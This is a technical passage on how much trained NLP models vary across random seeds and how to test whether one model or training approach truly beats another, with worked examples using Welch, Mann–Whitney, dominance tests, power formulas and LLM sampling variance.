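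The clearest counterexample comes from image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both on ordinary photographs, the same photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives accuracy and standard deviation in points.

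| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |

ResNet-50 lost 50 points on ObjectNet and 56 on pixelated images, but its spread was about twelve times as large on the pixelated images. ObjectNet is the more natural change, while the pixelated images are altered copies of the ordinary test photographs. Scores on the quantity tests were likewise steady on real text and unsteady on synthetic examples. A likely reason is that pixelation affects every image in a similar way, so a network that happens to cope with it gains on thousands of images at once. D'Amour and colleagues did not measure covariances, so this explanation is untested.

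The spread on ObjectNet is small, but for both networks it was significantly larger than the team would expect if errors fell at random among the runs. The spread on the ordinary images was not significantly larger than this.

### Three seeds, 96 artificial languages

A newer study used templates but found little spread. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built 96 artificial languages that share English word stems but differ in word order and grammatical endings. For each language they trained three copies of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 4.1 million sentences. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

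They tested 34 grammatical phenomena with 100 pairs of sentences each, built from templates in the language the model had learned. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. For example, in one language "Girlge teacher laughs" (the girl's teacher laughs) is correct and "Girlge teacher laughing" is not. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length, so guessing would score 50%. The average over all models was 88.4%.

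Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld converted each accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the three seeds. The median gap was 0.020, the mean was 0.061, and a tenth of the gaps were above 0.160. On most of the scale above chance, a gap of 0.02 is about one accuracy point, so the best and worst seeds typically differed by about one sentence pair in 100.

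Disagreement was higher on some of the phenomena with low accuracy. For example, the marking of subjects in certain subordinate clauses had a mean accuracy of 75.2% and a mean gap of 0.177, or about 9 points. Much of that gap could be noise. If a model passed each of 100 pairs independently with 75% probability, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the highest and lowest of three such scores would differ by about 7 points on average.

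The learning score also understates some disagreement between seeds because it compresses differences near and below chance. By its formula, seeds scoring 20% and 40% would differ by only about 0.01 in learning score. The overall finding of small gaps is therefore more trustworthy for phenomena the models learned well than for those they failed to learn.

These sentences come from the same grammar as the training data, so this is not an out-of-domain test. It does show that template-built examples can give steady scores when the training data contain plenty of evidence for the rule. That evidence was scarce in one case where the models did poorly. They had to put a possessive ending on phrases like "the selecting", and only 0.24% of such phrases in the training data were possessors. Accuracy was 75.9% and the mean gap was 0.141. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that this imbalance may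 explain the poor results, but did not test it.

### What might reduce the spread

McCoy and colleagues think their runs varied because training can end in many local minima that are equally good on MNLI. They propose two remedies, neither of which they tested. The first is a model with stronger built-in assumptions about language, which would make training more likely to end in some of those minima than in others. They point out that children hear very different sentences and still end up with similar grammars. The second is training data that cover more constructions, so that a solution that ignores one of them would no longer score well.

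The experiment with six types of network is the best evidence here that built-in assumptions can make runs agree, though agreement on the wrong rule would be no improvement. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements that suit the application, and argue that this needn't reduce accuracy because the training data already allow a good solution. They tested this on a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The model relied partly on the time of day staff ordered blood tests, and how much it did so varied between runs. A version trained without the timestamps was just as accurate on ordinary test data, but this preliminary result doesn't show that removing them made the runs agree.

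Scale alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the spread between runs. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every damaged image set, but its spread was larger than ResNet-50's on the images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet.

There is some direct evidence that more varied training data reduces the spread. In the 2025 study by Sälevä and colleagues, pooling 61 name-tagging datasets roughly halved the average spread across seeds. Those scores were in-domain, and pooling also gave many languages more training data, so the study doesn't show how much variety helps on unfamiliar text.

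Ensembling means training several models and combining their predictions by voting or averaging. It can raise average scores, as it did for the semantic role labeller described earlier, but its effect on underspecified rules depends on how many runs learn the right one. In an extreme case where each run learns either the right rule or the wrong one, and 60% learn the right one, a vote among eleven runs is right about 75% of the time. If only 19% learn the right one, the vote is right less than 1% of the time, so different ensembles almost always agree on the wrong answer.

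D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging all of the equally accurate models may be worse than carefully choosing one, because some of them generalise badly. They suggest averaging only models that meet the application's requirements. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier work used ensembles, new training methods and extra training examples to raise scores on stress sets, without checking whether the scores became more stable.

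Weight averaging combines the weights of several models into a single network, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. It can fail for models trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found that error rises along the line between the weights of two such models. A more modest option is to average copies saved during one run. Zhou and colleagues saved 117 copies of each model during training and found that two successive copies could have very different scores on the numerical stress set, so some of the final spread probably depends on when training stops. Averaging the copies might reduce that variation, but they did not try it.

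They also recommend stress sets with more varied words and sentence structures, which would lower the covariances and give steadier scores. Steadier scores wouldn't mean that the models had become more alike, since a varied test can average over rules on which the runs still disagree. For existing sets, they suggest reporting the two variance terms separately. A large covariance term means that the model handles many examples similarly, and that a high or low score may depend on only a few rules.

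Most of these measurements date from 2020 and cover models of BERT's generation. The newer studies by Sälevä and colleagues and by Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld are also consistent with the explanation that runs agree more when the training data contain more evidence. Neither study splits the variance into its two terms, so they can't show whether correlated examples still cause most of the spread in newer systems.

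## Deciding whether one model beats another

"Parser A beats parser B" can be a claim about two trained models or about two learning approaches, and the two claims need different kinds of evidence.

A company choosing between two trained parsers to install only needs to compare those two. The only source of chance is the choice of test sentences, so a paired bootstrap over sentences or McNemar's test is enough. The same applies when outsiders can't retrain the systems, as in a competition or with a model sold as a service. Bouthillier and colleagues note that their decision rule, covered below, doesn't apply in those cases.

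A paper that recommends a new architecture makes a claim about an approach, which readers will train with other seeds, so the evidence has to include several runs of each approach. Most comparisons use only one training-set size, but one approach may win with a small training set and lose with a large one, so Reimers and Gurevych define "superior" for a given task and range of training-set sizes.

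### One tagger against itself

Reimers and Gurevych (2018) measured how often common procedures find a difference between approaches when there is none. They trained one LSTM tagger 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, with the same code, settings and computer, changing only the random numbers. They then randomly split the runs into two equal groups and treated each group as a separate approach. At the usual 5% significance level, a sound procedure should find a difference in about 5% of comparisons.

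The table shows how often three procedures did so. The first two apply a bootstrap test over test sentences to one model from each side. The first uses a single run, and the second uses the best of 50 runs on the development set. The third applies Welch's t-test, explained below, to the scores of 25 runs from each side. The last column is the rank correlation between development and test scores.

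| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 | 25 runs each | Development–test correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity mentions (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% | 0.15 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% | 0.24 |
| Chunking (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 0.26 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% | 0.23 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% | 0.42 |
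| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% | 0.33 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% | −0.02 |

On English names, gaps of about 0.42 points or more were significant under the bootstrap test. But two runs of the tagger differed by more than 0.83 points 5% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.42 for the gap between two runs. If the gap is normally distributed around zero, two runs should differ by more than 0.42 points about 32% of the time, close to the 31% in the table.

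Many of these pairs probably do contain a better and a worse tagger, and the bootstrap test correctly detects the difference. Some of the excess over 5% may also come from errors that cluster within articles, which a bootstrap over sentences doesn't account for.

### Why picking the best development run doesn't fix this

It seems reasonable to train many copies, discard the poor ones and compare the best of each approach. Reimers and Gurevych show why this fails by splitting each score into the model's true performance and an error that comes from the limited size of the test or development set:

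development score = true performance + development error

test score = true performance + test error

Suppose approach A produces two models that both score 78 on the development set. One has a true performance of 80 and scored 2 points low by chance, and the other has a true performance of 76 and scored 2 points high. On the test set, chance errors of +1 and −1 give them scores of 81 and 75. The best model from approach B scores 79. Approach A therefore wins or loses depending on which of its two models the researchers keep, and they can't use the development scores to choose because the scores are equal.

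For two models with equal development scores, the difference in test scores works out as

test₁ − test₂ = (development error₂ − development error₁) + (test error₁ − test error₂)

In the example this is (2 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 6 points. A larger test set reduces only the (1 + 1). Reimers and Gurevych estimated how far apart two such models can be in practice, with a 95% limit of 0.69 points for English names and 3.68 points for ACE events.

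Choosing by development score does help a little. If development and test scores are roughly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain is

gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n draws, in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of test scores)

For the best of 50 English name taggers, this gives 0.23 × 2.25 × 0.30, or about 0.16 points. The false-positive rate on this task stopped falling after about 40 to 50 runs and was still 21% with 100 runs.

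Reimers and Gurevych recommend a development set about as large as the test set. That is sensible but not sufficient, because the English name data already have one.

This result also applies to Bethard's advice to tune the seed like any other setting and then test the two winners against each other. The test correctly compares those two winners, but another 50 seeds would produce two different ones, and the test result would often change. A team that wants to evaluate "train 50 and keep the best" as a procedure needs to repeat the whole procedure several times, which few teams have the resources to do.

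### Tests over several runs

Welch's t-test compares the means of two sets of runs. It divides the gap between the means by the standard error of that gap:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )

Here s is the standard deviation of each system's runs and n the number of runs. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two approaches were equally good. It comes from a t-distribution with

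df = ( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ]

degrees of freedom. The older Student's t-test assumes that both systems have the same spread, and Welch's version drops that assumption.

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) lists scores from reruns of the two 2016 name taggers. Lample's system has a mean of 90.75 and a standard deviation of 0.22 over 41 runs, and Ma and Hovy's has a mean of 90.56 and a standard deviation of 0.32 over 87 runs. The gap is 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.049, so t is 3.9 with 108 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.0002.

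The standard deviation for Ma and Hovy's system is larger here than the 0.24 points quoted earlier for 86 runs. The data in *Deep Dominance* seem to include one more run, with a score of 88.53, which is enough to raise the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.32.

A reader can run Welch's test from a results table that gives means, standard deviations and numbers of runs. The test assumes that the runs are independent and the scores roughly normal, and the normality assumption fails for fine-tuned models whose scores form two clumps. Even when a test uses a 5% threshold, it can find a difference that doesn't exist. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each and got p = 0.031, although the algorithms performed the same. The chance of at least one such false positive grows with every comparison. The Bonferroni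 correction compensates by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of A with every run of B and counts how often A is higher. If A's runs score 90.9, 91.0 and 91.2 and B's score 90.5, 90.8 and 91.1, A is higher in 7 of the 9 pairs. The test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and a single very low score can't dominate the result. It is less reliable when the two spreads are very different, because its p-value assumes that equally good systems have identical score distributions.

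With three runs per model, the Mann–Whitney U test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even if model A scores higher in all nine pairs of runs, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs each, A has to win all 16 pairs to reach significance, and with five each it can lose at most 2 of the 25.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works on matched pairs of runs, such as runs that share a data split. It ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones, assuming the differences are symmetric around their median. With five pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs and the 1% level at least eight. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ask contest entrants to submit at least six trained models.

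Pairing can make a comparison much more sensitive, because the variance of a difference is

variance of (A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both systems the same data splits and the same seed wherever possible. Sharing a split usually makes the scores rise and fall together, while sharing the seed for the starting weights of two different architectures does little, though they consider it harmless.

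Some authors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as Reimers and Gurevych did for the two name taggers. It can show that two score distributions differ. Colas and colleagues advise against using it to compare systems because it doesn't show which one is better.

### When the mean and the median point different ways

Dror and colleagues wanted a test that compares whole distributions of scores. One system is stochastically larger than another if it is at least as good at every quantile, from the worst runs to the best. This rarely holds for real systems, so Dror and colleagues adapted a test for "almost stochastic order", which measures how badly the condition fails.

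Suppose A's runs, in order, score 90.0, 90.6, 90.9 and 91.1, and B's score 90.2, 90.4, 90.6 and 90.8. The differences are −0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The violation ratio ε is the share of the squared differences that goes against A:

ε = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.15

An ε of 0 means that A is at least as good as B at every quantile, and an ε of 1 means the reverse. The test bootstraps the scores to find an upper confidence limit for ε, and A counts as better if that limit is below a threshold. The test makes few assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but it needs enough runs for the bootstrap to work.

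Dror and colleagues applied the test to 510 comparisons of taggers from Reimers and Gurevych's data. The scores in these two examples vary with the settings as well as the seed.

| Comparison | System | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging, accuracy | Adam | 92.24 | 93.19 | 6.04 | 17.46 | 95.56 |
| | RMSprop | 91.90 | 93.49 | 9.20 | 14.20 | 95.73 |
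| Name tagging, F1 | Variational dropout | 88.50 | 88.96 | 3.92 | 1.19 | 90.98 |
| | No dropout | 87.72 | 87.99 | 2.47 | 55.47 | 89.95 |

Adam has a higher mean score than RMSprop, another method for updating weights, but a lower median. The Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.46), while the dominance test favoured Adam (ε = 0.016). Variational dropout, which reuses the same random choices across a sentence, has a higher mean, median and maximum than no dropout, but the dominance test favoured no dropout (ε = 0.028). The dominance test squares the differences, so a few catastrophic runs outweigh an advantage of about a point in most of the others.

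Whether that verdict is right depends on what happens to failed runs. Someone who trains once and can't check the result should avoid the system that sometimes scores 1.19. But a score of 1.19 is obvious on any development set, and most teams would discard that run and keep the extra point.

Dror and colleagues' test reached a decision in all 510 comparisons, while a rule requiring both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation decided 49% of them and the Mann–Whitney test under 1%. They present this as evidence that their test is more powerful, but with their threshold of 0.5 it picks a winner unless the value is exactly 0.5, so it decides nearly every comparison by construction. The Mann–Whitney figure also seems surprisingly low, because that test doesn't need a strict order at every quantile, and with 225 and 2,599 runs it would normally detect a median gap of almost a point.

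Their more useful check was for false positives. They compared 255 score distributions with copies of themselves plus a little random noise. In 95% of cases ε was between 0.40 and 0.63, so a threshold of 0.4 would keep false positives below 5%. The rule based on the mean and standard deviation gave a false positive in half of these comparisons, so it should not be used.

Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, advise a stricter threshold of 0.2. They compared the dominance test with older tests on simulated, normally distributed scores. All the tests were one-sided, checking only whether A was better. The bootstrap test resamples the runs' scores, and the permutation test shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among them. In the last two columns, A really was better by a third of a standard deviation.

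| Test | False positives, 5 runs | False positives, 20 runs | Missed differences, 5 runs | Missed differences, 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t | 4.8% | 4.6% | 88% | 73% |
| Bootstrap over runs | 8.5% | 5.8% | 80% | 71% |
| Permutation | 2.9% | 4.7% | 92% | 74% |
| Wilcoxon | 2.9% | 4.3% | 93% | 75% |
| Mann–Whitney | 5.6% | 4.7% | 88% | 75% |
| Dominance, threshold 0.2 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 87% | 85% |

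With 20 runs, the dominance test has the fewest false positives but misses the most real differences. Ulmer and colleagues think this is worthwhile in research, where a false claim can mislead others. With five runs, the dominance test has no advantage in false positives, and the bootstrap produces too many of them. The choice of test matters much less than the number of runs, since no test in the table detects a gap this small more than 30% of the time.

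### A rule based on how often A wins

With enough runs, a significance test will detect a difference too small for anyone to care about. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a rule with a minimum size built in. It estimates P(A > B), the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B:

1. Train both systems n times, varying as many sources of randomness as possible and pairing the runs where possible.
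2. Compute the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
3. Resample the pairs to get a 95% bootstrap interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

If two systems have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, a 0.75 probability that one outscores the other corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ between their mean scores. The paper uses 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on its five tasks, and it recommends that each research community set its own standard.

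One simulation study measured the error rates of different rules for deciding whether one model beats another. Comparing one run of each system gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a fixed gap of about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement, gave under 5% false positives but missed about 90% of them. The study's own rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of them.

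For a 5% chance of each kind of error at P(A > B) = 0.75, they calculate that the rule needs

n = ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × 0.25) )² = 28.9

or 29 runs of each system. For a probability of 0.6, the same formula gives about 180.

Under this rule, a small experiment can pass where a larger one with the same win rate fails. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, and A passes. If A wins 200 of 290 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.74, and A fails because the upper end is below 0.75. Publishing the interval along with the verdict solves this problem.

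### Two BERT parsers

Fried and colleagues give the mean of five runs for each of their two BERT parsers, but no standard deviations. A reader can still work out how small the standard deviations would have to be for each gap between the parsers' means to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation.

Assume that both parsers have the same standard deviation s. The standard error of the gap is s × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.63s. With eight degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.31 for significance at the 5% level, so the gap must exceed

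2.31 × 0.63s = 1.46s

The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation at which each gap would still be significant, calculated by dividing the gap by 1.46.

| Test text | Chart | In-Order | In-Order's lead | Largest spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WSJ test section | 95.64 | 95.71 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Brown | 93.10 | 93.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| English Web Treebank | 88.72 | 89.27 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
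| Genia | 87.54 | 87.75 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Chinese Treebank test section | 92.14 | 91.81 | −0.33 | 0.23 |
| Chinese broadcast news | 88.21 | 88.41 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Chinese forums | 86.72 | 87.04 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Chinese blogs | 84.28 | 84.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chinese broadcast conversation | 76.35 | 75.88 | −0.47 | 0.32 |

Recent constituency parsers have run-to-run standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.12 points on the WSJ, so the 0.07-point gap could be real or noise. The gap on web text is more convincing. Even if the standard deviation there were three times the highest WSJ figure, it would be 0.36 points, just under the limit of 0.38. That multiple comes from He and Choi's semantic parsers, so it is only a rough guide for these two parsers.

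Making nine comparisons also requires a correction. With Bonferroni, the required gap rises from 1.46s to about 2.4s, so the spread on web text would have to be below 0.23 for the difference there to be significant. A spread that small is still plausible, but no longer a safe assumption.

In-Order leads on seven of the nine corpora. Two equally good parsers would give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time, even if the nine results were independent. They are not independent, because the four English results come from one set of trained parsers and the five Chinese results from another. One lucky set of five In-Order runs could therefore raise its scores on several corpora. The case for In-Order is stronger on exact match, where it leads on all nine corpora by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

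These calculations concern new runs on the same test sentences. A claim about new sentences as well needs a standard error with both sources of variation. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) includes one that would work equally well for parsers:

standard error² = S_d²/n + S_A²/k_A + S_B²/k_B

S_d is the standard deviation, across the n test items, of the difference between the two systems' run-averaged scores. S_A and S_B are the standard deviations across each system's runs, and k_A and k_B are the numbers of runs. Some seed noise enters both S_d and the run terms, so the formula slightly overestimates the uncertainty. As a check that needs no extra runs, the study also splits one model's five seeds into groups of three and two and compares them as if they were different models. None of these comparisons showed a difference.

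### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the true gap δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of a gap between two means of n runs is σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² runs of each system

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses this formula. With a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per system, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

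Detecting a half-point gap takes about 3 runs of each system if σ is 0.2 and about 63 if σ is 1. The formula uses the normal distribution, which underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small. In the first case, a t-test would need 4 runs instead of 3. The table applies the formula to standard deviations from earlier sections and averages the variances when two systems have different ones.

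| Comparison | Spread | Gap | Runs of each system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two constituency parsers on the WSJ | 0.10 | 0.07 | 33 |
| The 2016 name taggers, published gap | 0.24 and 0.18 | 0.27 | 10 |
| The 2016 name taggers, gap between rerun medians | 0.24 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 25 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.24 | 0.50 | 4 |
| BERT on HANS, swapped subjects and objects | 17 | 10 | 46 |
| BERT on HANS, swapped subjects and objects | 17 | 5 | 182 |

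The HANS rows are approximate, because scores that pile up near zero aren't normal.

With five runs per model, the usual number in a careful paper, a comparison has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about two standard deviations. A measured gap of 1.46 standard deviations is enough for significance, but if the true gap is also 1.46, about half of such experiments will not find a significant difference.

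The standard deviation σ is unknown before the experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating it with a pilot of about 10 seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement that matters before the main experiment. For paired runs, the formula for the number of runs uses the standard deviation of the differences. Even after ten runs, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate. The number of runs required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the experiment could need more than three times as many runs as planned.

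An underpowered test can easily miss a real effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared its method with four baselines over five seeds in one especially noisy setting and found no significant difference. In a simulation based on those seeds, when a baseline's worst case was 1.5 times as bad as the method's, a Mann–Whitney test detected the difference only 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The paper then increased the number of seeds to fifteen and found a significant difference from each baseline (p < 0.002). Adding seeds after a nonsignificant result raises the false-positive rate above the nominal level, but these p-values are small enough to allow for that.

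*Phantom Gains* recommends that authors state the statistical power of their test whenever they report no difference. It also shows that an interval computed from a single model can miss variation between training seeds. For one of its measures, a bootstrap over test problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, while three training seeds gave values from 0.55 to 1.53.

The smallest detectable gap can differ several times over between the two questions at the start of this section. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates it for both questions in its own experiments. A McNemar test on one trained run and 128 tasks, which compares two models, could detect a gap of about 12 points. A paired t-test on three seeds, which compares training methods, could detect gaps of 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison, or 19 to 90 points after correcting for six comparisons. Treating the three seeds'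 results as 384 independent tasks would lower the detectable gap to 7 points, but the paper calls this optimistic because the seeds varied so much.

### Comparisons outside the training domain

Out-of-domain comparisons depend on the ratio of the gap between the models' scores to the run-to-run standard deviation, and both can change with the text. If the gap stays the same and the standard deviation triples, the comparison needs nine times as many runs. A lead that five runs could establish on the WSJ would take 45 runs to establish on the new text, where five runs may not distinguish it from noise.

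The gap between two models can also grow out of domain, as it did when He and Choi added word embeddings to BERT. Welch's test gives p of about 0.007 for their 0.21-point gain on the WSJ and 0.04 for the 0.37-point gain on Brown. One more bad run could have pushed the p-value for Brown past 0.05, and the improvement would then have seemed to hold only in domain.

Rankings can also reverse between domains. The Chart parser leads on the Chinese Treebank and on broadcast conversation, while In-Order leads on broadcast news and forums. Without standard deviations, readers can't tell whether these are real reversals or chance differences between two parsers of about equal quality.

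Averaging scores over several domains gives one number and reduces noise, but it can hide a loss in one of them. Cui and colleagues' parser, for example, gained almost three points on average but got slightly worse on biomedical text. For parsing medical abstracts, the biomedical score is a better guide than the average.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe two alternatives. In 2006, Demšar recommended applying the Wilcoxon test, or the related Friedman test, to the models' scores across datasets. The sample size is then the number of datasets, and machine-learning papers often have only three to five, too few for significance at the two-sided 5% level even if one model wins on all of them. In 2017, Dror and colleagues proposed accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset, after a correction for multiple tests. This works with a handful of datasets but becomes very strict with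 dozens.

Neither method removes the dependence between scores that the same trained model gets on different domains. A simple way to handle it is to average each run's scores over the domains, then compare the two models' run averages with Welch's test. The result applies to new runs on these domains, but a claim about domains in general needs many domains, however many runs there are.

**Choosing runs on out-of-domain development data.** Runs that tie in domain can differ widely elsewhere, so it makes sense to pick the run that does best on a sample of the new text. The gain formula from earlier estimates how much this helps. BERT's standard deviation was 17 points on HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects. If scores on a development half and a test half had a correlation of 0.9, picking the best of ten runs would gain about 1.54 × 0.9 × 17, or 24 points. For a parser with a standard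 deviation of 0.2 points and a correlation of 0.23, the gain would be 0.07 points.

Text used to select a run no longer measures performance on unfamiliar material. A team that selects on forum posts can fairly claim to have a good model for forum posts, but needs to test on another domain to support a broader claim. Performance on one of D'Amour and colleagues' stress sets was a poor predictor of performance on another, so selecting on one domain may not improve results on others. Both systems in a comparison also need the same number of runs to choose from and the same development data.

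Reporting the worst run's score is useful to people who will train a model only once, because they may get a run from the bottom of the range. Readers can't tell from a mean of 19% on swapped subjects and objects that one BERT run scored 0. Two systems with the same mean can also differ most in their worst runs. However, the minimum is unstable. The extra run of Ma and Hovy's tagger lowers the worst score from 89.99 to 88.53 but the mean by only 0.02 points. Like the range, the minimum also depends on the number of runs, so a team that does more runs tends to report a lower worst score.

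Both problems are manageable if the two systems have the same number of runs and the paper reports that number beside the minimum. With five or ten runs, printing every score is even easier and lets readers apply whichever test fits their question.

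## Run-to-run variation in large language models

Comparing two approaches over several runs requires training each system several times, which almost nobody can do with a large language model. A company pretrains the model once, and everyone else queries it. Papers about these models still report "three runs", which can mean three trainings or three evaluations of one trained model on the same test questions. Below, "run" still means a complete training, and "pass" means one evaluation on the test questions.

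| What varies | What a repeat involves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled answers | Ask the same model the same questions again | One pass |
| Serving | Send identical requests again, at another time or to another server | One pass |
| Prompt wording | Rewrite the instructions and ask again | One pass |
| Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tune the same pretrained model again | One fine-tuning run and one pass |
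| Pretraining seed | Pretrain from new random weights | Out of reach for the largest models |

Anyone who can query a model can measure the effects of sampling, serving and prompt wording. Measuring the effect of the fine-tuning seed also takes enough compute to fine-tune the model several times. Researchers have measured the effect of the pretraining seed mostly on models far smaller than the ones people use.

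### Sampling, serving and prompts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

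Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular question right. With N questions and K sampled answers to each, the variance of the average score is

variance = ( variance of p across questions + average of p × (1 − p) / K ) / N

Suppose a model always gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 500. Its expected score is 75%. With one answer per question, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 0.79 points and random decoding contributes 1.12, which combine in quadrature to 1.37. The binomial formula for 75% accuracy on 1,000 questions also gives 1.37. So the binomial standard error already includes the variation from random decoding, and adding a separate term would count it twice.

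Ten answers per question reduce the standard error to 0.87 points, but additional answers cannot reduce it below 0.79. Treating the 10,000 answers as separate questions would give 0.43, half the correct figure.

Sampling noise shrinks as the test grows because each answer uses its own random draws. A new training seed changes the weights behind every answer at once, which is why scores on HANS still varied between training runs even with thousands of similar examples.

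Greedy decoding may not give identical answers every time, though in principle it should. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions, which alters the rounding just as it does in training. The rounding can change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost the same score. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so a long chain of reasoning has more chances to diverge than a one-word label. Companies also sometimes update a model without changing its name. Sending the same requests on several days is a simple check for both problems.

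Prompt wording is more like a setting than noise because someone chooses it, and its effect can be as large as the difference under study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and found a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions. The loss appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models they checked, so it looked like a real loss of ability. When they repeated the questions with a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. More training seeds would not have exposed the problem, because all 12 models were tested with the same format.

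### Retraining a model and rerunning it

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about seeds. After weeks of comparing training recipes with one run of each, Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained a single recipe with three seeds. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token, with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed set the starting values of those matrices and the order of the data. The score is an average over maths, commonsense and logic, on 1,000 Greek questions with greedy decoding.

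| Seed | Score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across runs and a range of 7.7 points. The range was larger than every difference the researchers had measured between recipes, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

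They put the test-sampling error of such a benchmark at ±3.4 points and call the training variation roughly twice as large, but this compares the range across runs with half the width of an interval. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as its size suggests, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times that. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even 2.3 is larger than the standard error from test sampling.

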